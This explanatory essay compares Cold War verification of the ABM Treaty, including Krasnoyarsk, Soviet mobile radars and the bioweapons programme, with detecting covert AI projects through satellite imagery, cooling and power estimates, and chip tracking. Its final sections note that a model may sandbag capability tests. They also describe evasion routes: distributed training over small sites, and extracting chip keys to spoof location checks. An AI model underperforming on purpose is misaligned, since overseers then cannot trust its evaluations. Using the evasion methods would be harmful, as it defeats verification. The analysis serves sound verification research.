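This second argument came from a statement the US delegation had made in April 1972, without Soviet agreement, about what it would regard as a test in an ABM mode. The statement exempted radars used for range safety and instrumentation. Graybeal told the senators that it "may have hurt us".

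The suspicious tracking stopped a short time later, as Washington wanted, but American officials still did not know which explanation was right. The Soviet Union might have stopped because it had been caught cheating, or it might have been innocent and wanted to avoid a quarrel. The officials could still be fairly confident that the SA-5 was no missile defence. To become one, it would have needed much more testing and extensive, visible changes to its other components, and nobody had seen any such changes.

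The Heritage Foundation, a critic of the treaty, presumed in a 1983 paper that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles now had an ABM role, partly because Soviet crews had repeatedly tested them above 100,000 feet (30 kilometres). Almost no aircraft fly that high, so the tests were a fair reason for suspicion. But a missile that can reach that height may still lack a radar and fuse that work against a warhead.

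A more exact definition of a forbidden test might have helped, and in 1978 the two sides agreed on one. Buchheim, Graybeal's successor, recorded that a missile merely passing through the field of view of certain radars would not count as being tracked by them. Any remaining ambiguity was to go back to the SCC. Graybeal warned that exact limits could invite the other side to design around them, while vaguer language left more room to object. A similar problem arose with a June 1985 understanding about operating air-defence and ABM equipment at the same time, which covered only periods when strategic missiles or ABM interceptors were in flight. By 1988 the American delegation had instructions, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, to complain that ABM radars were operating during launches of anti-aircraft missiles, a situation the understanding did not cover.

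### The SA-10 and SA-12

The same problem arose with the SA-10, another, newer anti-aircraft system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments*, Congressman Robin Beard charged that Soviet crews had tested its radar in an ABM mode twice in one year. The Reagan administration had worries about the SA-10 but never made a firm finding.

The SA-12 was harder still to judge because it had a legal role against some ballistic missiles. The treaty restricted defences against strategic missiles, but not against shorter-range battlefield missiles. A missile with a range of 500 kilometres comes down at a little over two kilometres a second, and an intercontinental warhead at about seven. Other missiles, including some carried by submarines, come down at speeds in between, so a good defence against battlefield missiles might have some value against strategic ones.

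American intelligence could count and locate these systems. Senator Helms had asked about reports of 3,000 SA-10 launchers, and the draft answers that Staples circulated in August 1987 gave a figure of about 1,100. According to the same draft, the only SA-12 brigade of the relevant version was at Stryy in western Ukraine, 125 kilometres from a new early-warning radar. American negotiators had warned in 1970 about anti-aircraft missiles near such radars, but the treaty did not ban placing them there.

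The officials wrote that any estimate of whether the SA-12 could stop strategic missiles depended on assumptions about design features "which we cannot determine". Different assumptions led to different conclusions, and the agencies disagreed. To determine those features, analysts would have needed to examine the equipment, read its specifications or watch a revealing test.

In the 1970s American analysts saw silos of an unfamiliar design being built at several Soviet missile sites. If the silos had been for missiles, they would have violated the 1972 agreement on offensive weapons. Soviet officials said they were launch-control centres, and after two years of discussion and further intelligence the United States accepted this explanation in early 1977.

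Analysts could also be too suspicious. In 1985 the Pentagon's booklet *Soviet Military Power* claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and it included a drawing of one firing from a domed building at Sary-Shagan. In February 1987, according to Hoffman, Velikhov proposed letting Americans see the site. Central Committee staff objected that visitors would notice how old the equipment was, and the leadership refused. When a group of American scientists visited in July 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers comparable to industrial ones sold in the West. Their operators had never managed to get a reflection off a satellite, though they had been trying.

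### Radars that could move

Much of the warning that satellites gave depended on construction being slow. Howard Stoertz, a senior American intelligence officer, told the senators in 1979 that the radar and launch installations of the original Moscow system were each about the size of the US Capitol and that the system had taken seven to nine years to complete. By then, Soviet engineers were developing a system whose individual launch sites might take about six months to build. With a delay as long as the one at Krasnoyarsk, interpreters would have found such a site long after it was finished.

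The new system had two main radars. Flat Twin tracked incoming warheads and Pawn Shop guided the interceptors. Crews could take a Flat Twin apart and reassemble it elsewhere, while a Pawn Shop fitted into a container about the size of a van. The treaty banned mobile land-based systems, but American officials in 1979 described these radars as rapidly deployable rather than mobile, because the main one needed an excavation and a substantial base. Stoertz thought the Soviet Union wanted the system in case either side left the treaty.

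*U.S. spy satellites can keep their eyes on the smallest details* (Jack Anderson's Washington Letter, 1986) cites a secret National Security Council report that satellites recorded every stage of one of these moves, a Flat Twin's 3,600-mile journey from Sary-Shagan to the Kamchatka peninsula. This Flat Twin was apparently the radar that the State Department reported on Kamchatka in October 1975.

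The dispute over the new radar on Kamchatka was about whether the peninsula legally counted as an existing test range. The treaty let each side put ABM radars for testing at its existing ranges but did not list those ranges. In 1972 the Americans had handed over a list that left Kamchatka out, and the Soviet delegation had neither confirmed nor corrected it. An older ABM radar already stood on the peninsula, which supported the Soviet view that Kamchatka had been a test range all along. The United States did not think the new radar strategically important and raised the matter mainly to set the record straight. Moscow then confirmed that Sary-Shagan and Kamchatka were its only ABM test ranges. The Standing Consultative Commission also agreed that a government opening another range would have to announce it within 30 days of starting construction, not counting excavation.

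By 1987 a Flat Twin and a Pawn Shop had disappeared from Sary-Shagan, and Helms suggested that Moscow might have deployed them secretly, along with many mass-produced copies, as part of a nationwide defence. According to the draft answers that Staples circulated, one of each had gone to an electronics plant near Gomel, in Belarus. Officials did not know why, and they were still studying whether the move broke the treaty. They had no evidence of mass production or secret deployment, and in response to Helms's suggestion they put the chance of a widespread deployment at roughly 10 percent.

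That figure estimates what the Soviet leadership would do, not the chance that satellites would miss a deployment. The two are connected, because officials would have worried more about missing evidence if they had thought a deployment was easy to hide. Factories could have built radars indoors for some time without anyone noticing. But the launch complexes would have had to be built outdoors, and the draft's two to five years for each complex is much longer than Stoertz's six months for a single launch site.

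In December 1987 Reagan wrote to Congress that the radar at Gomel was a further violation (Reagan Library, 1987). The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported the charge the next day, while the two governments were hurrying to exchange data for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They still signed that treaty a few days later.

American officials visited the Gomel plant that month and found that the equipment was not working, but the United States did not change its finding. The 1978 agreement banned radars of a type tested in an ABM mode outside ABM areas and test ranges, whatever their purpose, and the United States counted the base that Soviet workers had built for the Flat Twin as the start of deployment. In 1988 it demanded that the Soviet Union cut up or crush every part of both radars.

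The complaint was legally reasonable, but the danger was small because one radar of each type, without interceptors, could not have defended much. A third Pawn Shop that American officials could not account for was a more awkward problem, because if one container was missing, others might be too. Moscow's explanation did not satisfy the officials, and satellites could not see inside the buildings where more might be hidden.

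### When both sides could see the radar

Some American radars were easy to find but hard to classify under the treaty. The best known were at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, which had scanned for Soviet missiles since the early 1960s. In the 1980s the United States began replacing their old antennas with large phased arrays. Soviet officials objected that these were new early-warning radars outside American territory and therefore broke the periphery rule. American officials answered that the rule applied only to future deployments, and that they were modernising stations older than the treaty.

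Both sides agreed on where the radars stood and what they were for, but they disagreed on whether a new antenna of a different kind at an old station counts as a new radar, which the treaty does not define. Moscow had a respectable case on the wording, especially at Fylingdales, where the new radar has three faces and covers every direction. Its case was much weaker given the purpose of the rule. A radar in Greenland or Yorkshire is far from the American cities and missile fields that an illegal defence would protect, and badly placed to guide interceptors defending them.

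Soviet officials also complained about radars inside the United States. In 1975, according to Senate Foreign Relations Committee documents, they suggested that a new phased-array radar on Shemya, in the Aleutian Islands, was for missile defence. The Americans said it was for early warning, space tracking and national technical means of verification. *Time*'s *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reports that Moscow later answered complaints about Krasnoyarsk by pointing to two early-warning radars under construction in Texas and Georgia. Each covers about 240 degrees, so even on a straight coast it would cover some territory inland on both sides. *Time* considered the charge weak because the radars stood on the periphery. But the treaty also required them to face outward, and it did not set a maximum angle.

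In 2000 Russia's Defence Ministry accused the United States, which had earlier accused Moscow over Krasnoyarsk, of breaking the treaty with a radar at Vardø, in northern Norway, about 60 kilometres from the Russian border. American and Norwegian officials said it tracked debris in space. According to the Russian account in The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty*, the radar, called Globus II, was built in the United States, tested in California in 1995 and handed over to Norwegian military intelligence. An unnamed Russian general said that anyone interested in debris would have put it near the equator, not beside a Russian launch site and the Northern Fleet.

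Theodore Postol, an American physicist and expert on warning radars, agreed that a site nearer the equator would make more sense. But Vardø is better placed to see debris in polar orbits. An object 800 kilometres up is visible from as far as about 3,000 kilometres away along the ground, and Vardø is about 2,200 kilometres from the North Pole, so debris that crosses the pole at that height rises above Vardø's horizon on every orbit. A radar on the equator would have it in view on only about three orbits in ten, although it could also see debris that never comes near the Arctic. Much of the debris in low orbits passes over high latitudes, so the Western explanation was plausible to that extent.

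It was probably incomplete, though. The Norwegian defence minister said she could not discuss the radar's intelligence tasks because they were secret. Postol thought it could follow the warheads and decoys of Russian test missiles for 10 to 15 minutes and record how they looked to radar, which would help the designers of an American missile defence. Collecting such data is not the same as directing interceptors, and he said only that the radar violated the "spirit" of the treaty. He suggested either tearing it down or switching it off during Russian missile tests. Switching it off would have limited the data it could collect without requiring the two sides to agree on its purpose. The dispute was still unsettled when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

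### The biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union's most serious known violation of an arms agreement in these years was its biological weapons programme. In 1972, the year of the ABM Treaty, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it then expanded the programme. Much of the work went on under Biopreparat, an organisation with tens of thousands of employees that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines.

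Satellites could reveal very little about biological weapons production. The tanks are indoors, and a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. American analysts suspected some military sites, including a compound in Sverdlovsk and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea, but a photograph of a guarded laboratory could not show whether it housed a weapons programme or legal research on defence against disease. The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no routine inspections. A government with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

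The strongest outside clue came from an accident in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax killed more than 60 people in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the military compound, but some respected scientists found the Soviet explanation believable, since anthrax does spread through meat. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then Russia's president, acknowledged that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

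Washington accused Moscow of breaking the convention during the 1980s, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* lists the convention among a dozen or so disputed agreements and activities. The American case mixed good and bad evidence. American officials also claimed that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Laos and Cambodia, but many scientists later concluded that the yellow spots were bee droppings. Doubts about that charge gave sceptics some reason to doubt the others.

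Outsiders lacked a source who had worked inside the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's speech about Krasnoyarsk. By then the convention had been in force for more than 14 years. Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, and he described a programme far larger than Western governments had imagined. British and American officials protested privately in 1990 and visited several sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed and extended Pasechnik's account.

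### How often was cheating caught?

In September 1979, five months after the Sverdlovsk leak, Graybeal told the senators that he did not believe the Soviets would enter "any agreement" on which they planned to cheat. He reasoned that a cheat always risks being caught, and that secrecy costs money, delays the work and makes a weapon less reliable if its builders can't test it properly. This reasoning was sensible for missiles. The difficulties are great for a missile defence, which has to be tested against missiles on ranges that the other side watches. They were much smaller for germs, which scientists could grow inside a factory and test on animals on a remote island.

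The success at Krasnoyarsk doesn't show how often cheating is caught. Everard quotes Amrom Katz, an American expert on reconnaissance: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". If outsiders know of three violations, there may have been three in all or 30. The list of discovered violations is the same in either case, and it will overrepresent large objects like the radar.

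The same problem affects what we should conclude when a search finds nothing. Suppose analysts start with a probability p that a government is cheating, and their search would find the cheating, if it exists, with probability d. After an empty search, and ignoring false alarms, the probability of cheating is

p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

With a starting probability of 30 percent, chosen only for illustration, the results are:

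| Chance that the search would find the cheating | Probability of cheating after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 10% | 28% |

A satellite search that finds nothing is strong evidence that no chain of large radars exists, but it is hardly any evidence that there is no weapons laboratory inside a vaccine plant.

Analysts can estimate d better by comparing what they found with a fuller record from another source. The senators heard about a small example from 1975. Moscow had to retire older launchers if it went above 740 submarine missile launchers, and American intelligence expected it to report six over that threshold. Moscow reported 23, and the Americans checked and agreed. This was not a violation, because the Soviets had already begun dismantling 34 old launchers, but the American estimate of newly active launchers had been far too low.

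Since 1989, defectors and opened archives have revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but no hidden network of Soviet missile defences has come to light. This is better evidence than Krasnoyarsk alone that satellites were good at finding large ABM installations. It can't show how many smaller violations remain unknown, because defectors and archives have revealed only part of what the Soviet government kept secret.

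## What can be seen of a covert AI project from outside

American imagery analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar before it was working because a nationwide missile defence needed such radars, and each one was large, slow to build and visible from above. A covert AI project, one that a state hides from the other parties to an agreement limiting AI, would be about as easy to find if it also depended on something large, slow to build and visible from above.

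The obvious place to look for a covert AI project is the supply of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Compute comes from specialised chips, and only a few factories in the world can make the best ones. The chips also need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling.

| Part of an AI project | Can a project do without it? | Size and building time | Visible from above? |
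|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centre | Yes, if it can spread its chips over smaller sites | Very large; often under two years | Yes, but it can look like a warehouse |
| Electricity supply | No | Grows with the number of chips | The equipment is, but not what the electricity is for |
| Cooling | No | Grows with the number of chips | Usually |
| Advanced chip factory | Yes, if it already has chips | Very large; several years | Yes, but not which chips it makes |
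| Chips | No | Small; months | No |

Every AI project needs chips, power and cooling. But the chips are too small for a satellite to photograph, and a project with fewer chips needs less power and cooling.

### Recognising a large data centre

In 2026 an imagery analyst tested how much ordinary satellite photographs show about data centres, and published the results in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study concentrated on the largest sites, of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The analyst looked for a big building with a flat, pale roof and then for the equipment around it: a substation, rows of backup generators, and cooling units with fans on top. If a building of that size has only lorries and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. Most of the features the analyst looked for are visible at a resolution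 of 50 centimetres, but the small fans on some cooling units are visible only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres.

One test site was at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna was building a 100 MW data centre. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground. A free satellite picture from the day before shows the outline of the plot and disturbed earth, which supports the announcement. The picture's resolution was ten metres, the same as the best-known civilian satellite had in 1987. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August. Unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures", its claim was about four months early.

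The other site was Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Aerial photographs from the spring of 2025 showed 35 gas turbines there, when xAI had permission for 15, according to the study. After local people complained, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. As with the missile launchers around Moscow, if a rule limits the number of turbines, an outsider can check compliance by counting them.

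In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The study concludes that such photographs are good for following construction but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The same difficulty in searching for an unknown site delayed the discovery of the radar. A photograph of Ajman from May 2024, five months before the announcement, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, but nothing that would have identified the site as a future data centre.

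### From fans to chips

Photographs of the outside can also give a rough idea of how many chips are inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out how this non-profit research institute makes such estimates. Nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat, so a site's cooling equipment has to match its power use. Epoch AI's analysts count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate

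IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power that goes to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Dividing the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server, gives the number of chips.

Estimating a data centre's power from its cooling equipment can work very well. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these, analysts calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They typically expect four out of five estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power. Mistaking one kind of cooler for another can make an estimate badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, this mistake produced an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings,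 which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans.

Epoch AI has used the method in China, where builders publish less. Its *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when workers began clearing the land after an official ceremony. The site had three zones, and the analysts could tell that one lacked the cooling for AI work. In June 2025, coloured smears on some of the first building's fans showed that they were turning, so the building was in use. In March 2026, water vapour above its cooling towers suggested that it was still running. Two more buildings came into use in May and August, judging by their finished structures, similar smears on their fans and, at one building, parked cars. The site then had about 170 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The analysts could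 not identify the chips from the pictures, so they inferred the type from what Huawei makes and what the company had disclosed.

The first building at Horinger went into use 20 months after land clearing began. American interpreters took longer than that just to notice the Krasnoyarsk radar. Another gap in coverage like the one in 1981 and 1982 is unlikely, because free satellite pictures now appear frequently, but someone still has to recognise what is being built before it is finished.

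### How much outsiders have found

In November 2025, Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported. The estimate came from 13 large American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in customers' hands, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent, across 86 sites. The latest figure, for 3 December 2026, is 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at the sites and the world total.

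Coverage tripled in a year, but mostly by adding data centres whose owners were not hiding them. The analysts start from company announcements, press reports, social media posts and building permits. When the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, they searched satellite pictures of a single county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they also found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site. A covert builder would file no public permits and give no interviews, so the analysts would have to search a whole country.

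Much of the missing 54 percent is probably in ordinary data centres that nobody has mapped yet, including many below 100 MW, so it should not be treated as hidden. An intelligence agency with sharper cameras, intercepted messages and informers would presumably find more of them. Epoch AI's figure doesn't show how well such an agency would do against a government that was trying to hide them.

Informers may matter most before construction starts, when there is nothing to photograph, as was the case at Krasnoyarsk. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a planned site of about one gigawatt at Ulanqab, which could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. Reporters learned of the plan from people familiar with the project.

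### Heat, electricity and exhaust

A builder can hide almost any equipment under a roof, but the heat it produces still has to escape. A data centre that removed 100 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would evaporate about 3,600 tonnes of water a day. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, therefore consider infrared images particularly promising for finding data centres that ordinary photographs miss. Infrared satellites are improving, and HotSat-2, a commercial one launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which should be enough to distinguish one warm roof from the next. The Federation of American Scientists recommended such images for later research but did not test them.

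An infrared image can show that a site is warm, but not why. Steelworks, chemical plants and power stations also give off a lot of heat, and a country the size of China or the United States has thousands of them. Infrared would be most useful for checking a building that analysts already suspect. For example, if a supposed warehouse gave off 50 MW of heat, there would be good reason to ask its owner for an explanation.

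Records of electricity use have similar limits. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could obtain another country's grid data by espionage, or measure grid activity with its own devices, and use the data to estimate roughly how much computation was done. They expect this to catch only large violations. The data would also be hard to interpret if the data centre shared a site with another heavy electricity user, or if the builder divided the chips among several smaller sites.

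Some operators now generate their own power by burning gas, which emits nitrogen oxides. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports measurements of the gas plant that feeds Colossus 2, a larger successor to the Memphis site. Colossus 2 needs nearly one gigawatt, and the researchers detected the plant's emissions with TEMPO, a NASA instrument that observes the United States every hour, even though each of its pixels covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres. But they knew that the plant, about 1.5 kilometres away in the next state, served a data centre. A plant that supplied a town could have produced the same plume. A site that ran on hydroelectric or nuclear power, or on the public grid, would produce no plume of its own.

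### How large a forbidden training run would be

The signs described so far are strongest for sites of 100 MW or more, so their value depends on how much power a violation needs. Suppose that an agreement forbids a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that a government wants to finish one in 100 days. Wasil and colleagues put the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run would be some fifty times larger. Assume also that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. Then

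5 × 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

5.8 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 145,000 chips

145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 200 MW

The methods above can easily detect a 200 MW site, but a site of that size is no longer especially large. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 had the most compute, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. At the assumed speed, Colossus 2 could finish the run in 13 days and Horinger in about six months.

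The assumed speed is about a fifth of the H100's theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, the format that Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use for training. A skilled team might get more out of each chip and need fewer of them. The power per chip varies more. Based on Epoch AI's figures and its usual allowance of 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overheads, Colossus 2 in the United States needs 1.0 to 1.2 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, while Horinger in China, with its less efficient Huawei chips, needs 2.5 to 2.9. The same run would take roughly 150 to 170 MW with Colossus 2's chips and 360 to 430 MW with Horinger's. The assumed 1.4 kilowatts is a reasonable middle value, but a government that had to rely on Huawei's chips would need about twice as much power as the example suggests.

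The assumption with the greatest effect concerns algorithms. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, the example shrinks quickly:

| Years later | FLOP for the same result | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 48,000 | 68 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 16,000 | 23 MW |
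| 3 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |

The factor of three is uncertain, and small differences in it compound. After three years, the run would still need 25 MW with a factor of two, but only 1.6 MW with a factor of five. Progress might also slow if an agreement closed the laboratories whose experiments produce it. But the table leaves out improvements in the chips themselves, which would further reduce the power needed.

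*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. This seems optimistic compared with the Federation of American Scientists' study, which mainly covered sites of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings in the middle of a city. In the example, the run's power use drops below 50 MW during the second year and below 10 MW during the third.

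The main difference from the Krasnoyarsk radar is that no comparable physical limit fixes the size of a data centre. A radar's detection range depends on its power and the area of its antenna, so Soviet engineers could not have made the station ten times smaller and still detected warheads thousands of kilometres away.

A government might not have to wait for better algorithms. It could use distributed training, in which several data centres work on one system as if they were a single site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 5,000 chips as an example of a small or medium site that could take part. The 145,000 chips of the original run would fill 29 such sites, each drawing about 7 MW. Training would be less efficient because the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data over long distances, and 29 sites would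 need more staff, who might talk. But satellite pictures alone would probably not reveal the sites.

### Following the chips instead

Scher and Thiergart conclude that a verifier should rely mainly on tracking chips, not on finding secret data centres. Their reasons are that training can be distributed, hidden buildings are hard to find, chips are closer to what an agreement would limit, and chips pass through a narrow supply chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They treat satellite pictures and open sources as less robust supplements to interviews, whistleblowers, national intelligence, and devices in or beside the chips.

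The supply chain for AI chips is very narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the step that packages them with their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only three companies that make the fast memory these chips need. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Of the things a covert AI project might need, chip factories are the most like the Krasnoyarsk radar. They are large, few and slow to build, and a project that needs new chips can't do without one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a factory for frontier AI chips would have to be too big and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

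A tracking system would record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Inspectors would count the chips there and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart note that inspectors could start doing this immediately if governments let them in. That access is a lot to ask of governments, and the ABM Treaty avoided the need for it by relying on satellites.

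Chips could also report their own location, which would be less intrusive. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres away. A cheat can delay a reply but can't speed one up, so a chip cannot appear closer to the server than it is. Several servers in different places can narrow the location further. The weak point is that each chip proves its identity with a secret key, and somebody who extracted the key could have another device answer while the real chip worked somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would probably need better protection against tampering before anyone could rely on this method.

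### Old stocks, smuggling and domestic production

Chip tracking works best for chips not yet made. The many chips already in use are harder to track. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the existing stock needed over 10 gigawatts of power. Koopmanschap and Barten use a later total of 20.2 million H100 equivalents, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner.

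The 145,000 chips in the example are about 0.7 percent of that total, so a government could account for 99 percent of the chips and still miss enough for the forbidden run. Three years later, on the same assumptions about algorithms, the run would need only 5,400 chips, or fewer than three in every 10,000.

The figures for ownership are much less exact. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its ownership data relies on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. These sources work well enough for the largest companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* attributes 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. But this method is indirect, and knowing who bought a chip doesn't establish where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

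When an agreement took effect, each member would have to declare the chips it had, and the others would have to decide whether to believe it. If new chips were controlled from then on, nobody could add to a secret stock, so the search for hidden chips would be a single large task at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten think this search is the first part of verification to become unmanageable as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They also find that existing proposals for AI agreements give it less attention than they give to monitoring known sites.

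Smuggling would make a covert project's chips hard to track again. Chips are small and valuable, and 145,000 of them, at eight to a server, would make about 18,000 servers, which would fit into a few hundred shipping containers. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing customs data with the needs of declared data centres, so that a surge in imports to one region would stand out. They also suggest that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. The United States already checks what foreign buyers do with exported weapons, before and after delivery, under a programme called Blue Lantern. Such checks can expose a shipment with inconsistent paperwork, but they are less effective when the shipment goes through front companies in other countries, because no single record then shows the real buyer. A smuggler who needed only a few thousand chips could also spread them over many small consignments.

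A country that makes its own chips would not have to smuggle them, so customs records would not reveal them. The usual reassurance is that China's chip production is far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei's output to half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI thinks the main constraint is fast memory, and estimates that Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply.

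That matters a great deal for commercial competition but much less for detecting cheating, because a covert project would not have to match Nvidia. It would need the equivalent of 145,000 H100s, and Huawei has already installed more than half that number at Horinger alone.

Outsiders can estimate how many chips Chinese factories could produce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively put the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip maker, at 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. It added that Huawei was building its own factories. Satellites can photograph these plants, but the same production lines can make processors for both phones and AI, and photographs can't show how much of the output goes to each. An error of a few percent in such an estimate could hide enough chips for a small covert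 site. For a better estimate, a foreign government would need inspectors inside the factories or a source among their workers.

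## Telling forbidden AI work from permitted AI work

A foreign government that has found a data centre and knows roughly how many chips it holds must still work out what the chips are doing, which is harder than working out what the radar was for. American analysts could reject the space-tracking claim because the radar's antennas faced the wrong part of the sky, and Soviet engineers could not turn the 86-metre building. But the same chips, with the same power supply and cooling, can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), power use alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling.

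Some false accounts would still look odd. Baker and colleagues suggest being suspicious of an AI company that claims to spend a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations. The Soviet space-tracking claim was implausible in much the same way. But a government with something to hide could say that the site serves customers, as many large data centres do. In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that satellites and spies can show a country's AI activity in broad terms, but can't reliably reveal the details of every computation in a rival's data centres.

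### Three kinds of rule

The rule determines how much an inspector has to learn about a computation. Negotiators could limit a site's capacity, limit the computation that goes into one model, or ban models with a certain ability.

A cap on capacity is the easiest limit to check. If no site may hold more than the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, inspectors can establish a violation by counting chips, so the operator gains nothing by lying about what the chips do. For a cap on one owner's total capacity, Baker and colleagues note that a verifier needs only a declaration of the chips and a search for undeclared ones. But a cap on each site does little against distributed training, because three lawful sites of 50,000 chips each could together carry out the forbidden 145,000-chip run from the earlier example.

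A cap on a training run is closer to what worries people, but it must define a single run. A developer could train a model to just below the limit, save it, and continue a month later under another name, so the rule would have to count all the computation in a model's history. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training, the first stage, and warn that later agreements might also have to cover further training and the use of finished models.

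A ban on a capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, addresses the danger most directly. To establish a violation, inspectors would have to know that the model exists, get access to it and have a test that both sides accept. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is so young that many important properties may be impossible to verify even if inspectors have access. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, so a poor result does not prove that it lacks the ability.

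| Rule | What the parties must define | Evidence of a violation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on a site's capacity | Which chips count, how fast each is, what counts as one site | More chips than allowed | Several lawful sites can train one model |
| Cap on one training run | The limit in FLOP, and which stages and earlier models count | Records or measurements of too much computation for one model | Work missing from the records |
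| Ban on a capability | The tests, the threshold, who runs them | The model's test results | Undeclared models, and models that underperform |

A limit in FLOP, like the periphery rule, is a checkable substitute for what worries the parties. Baker and colleagues accept that such a limit may not fully capture what the parties want to prevent.

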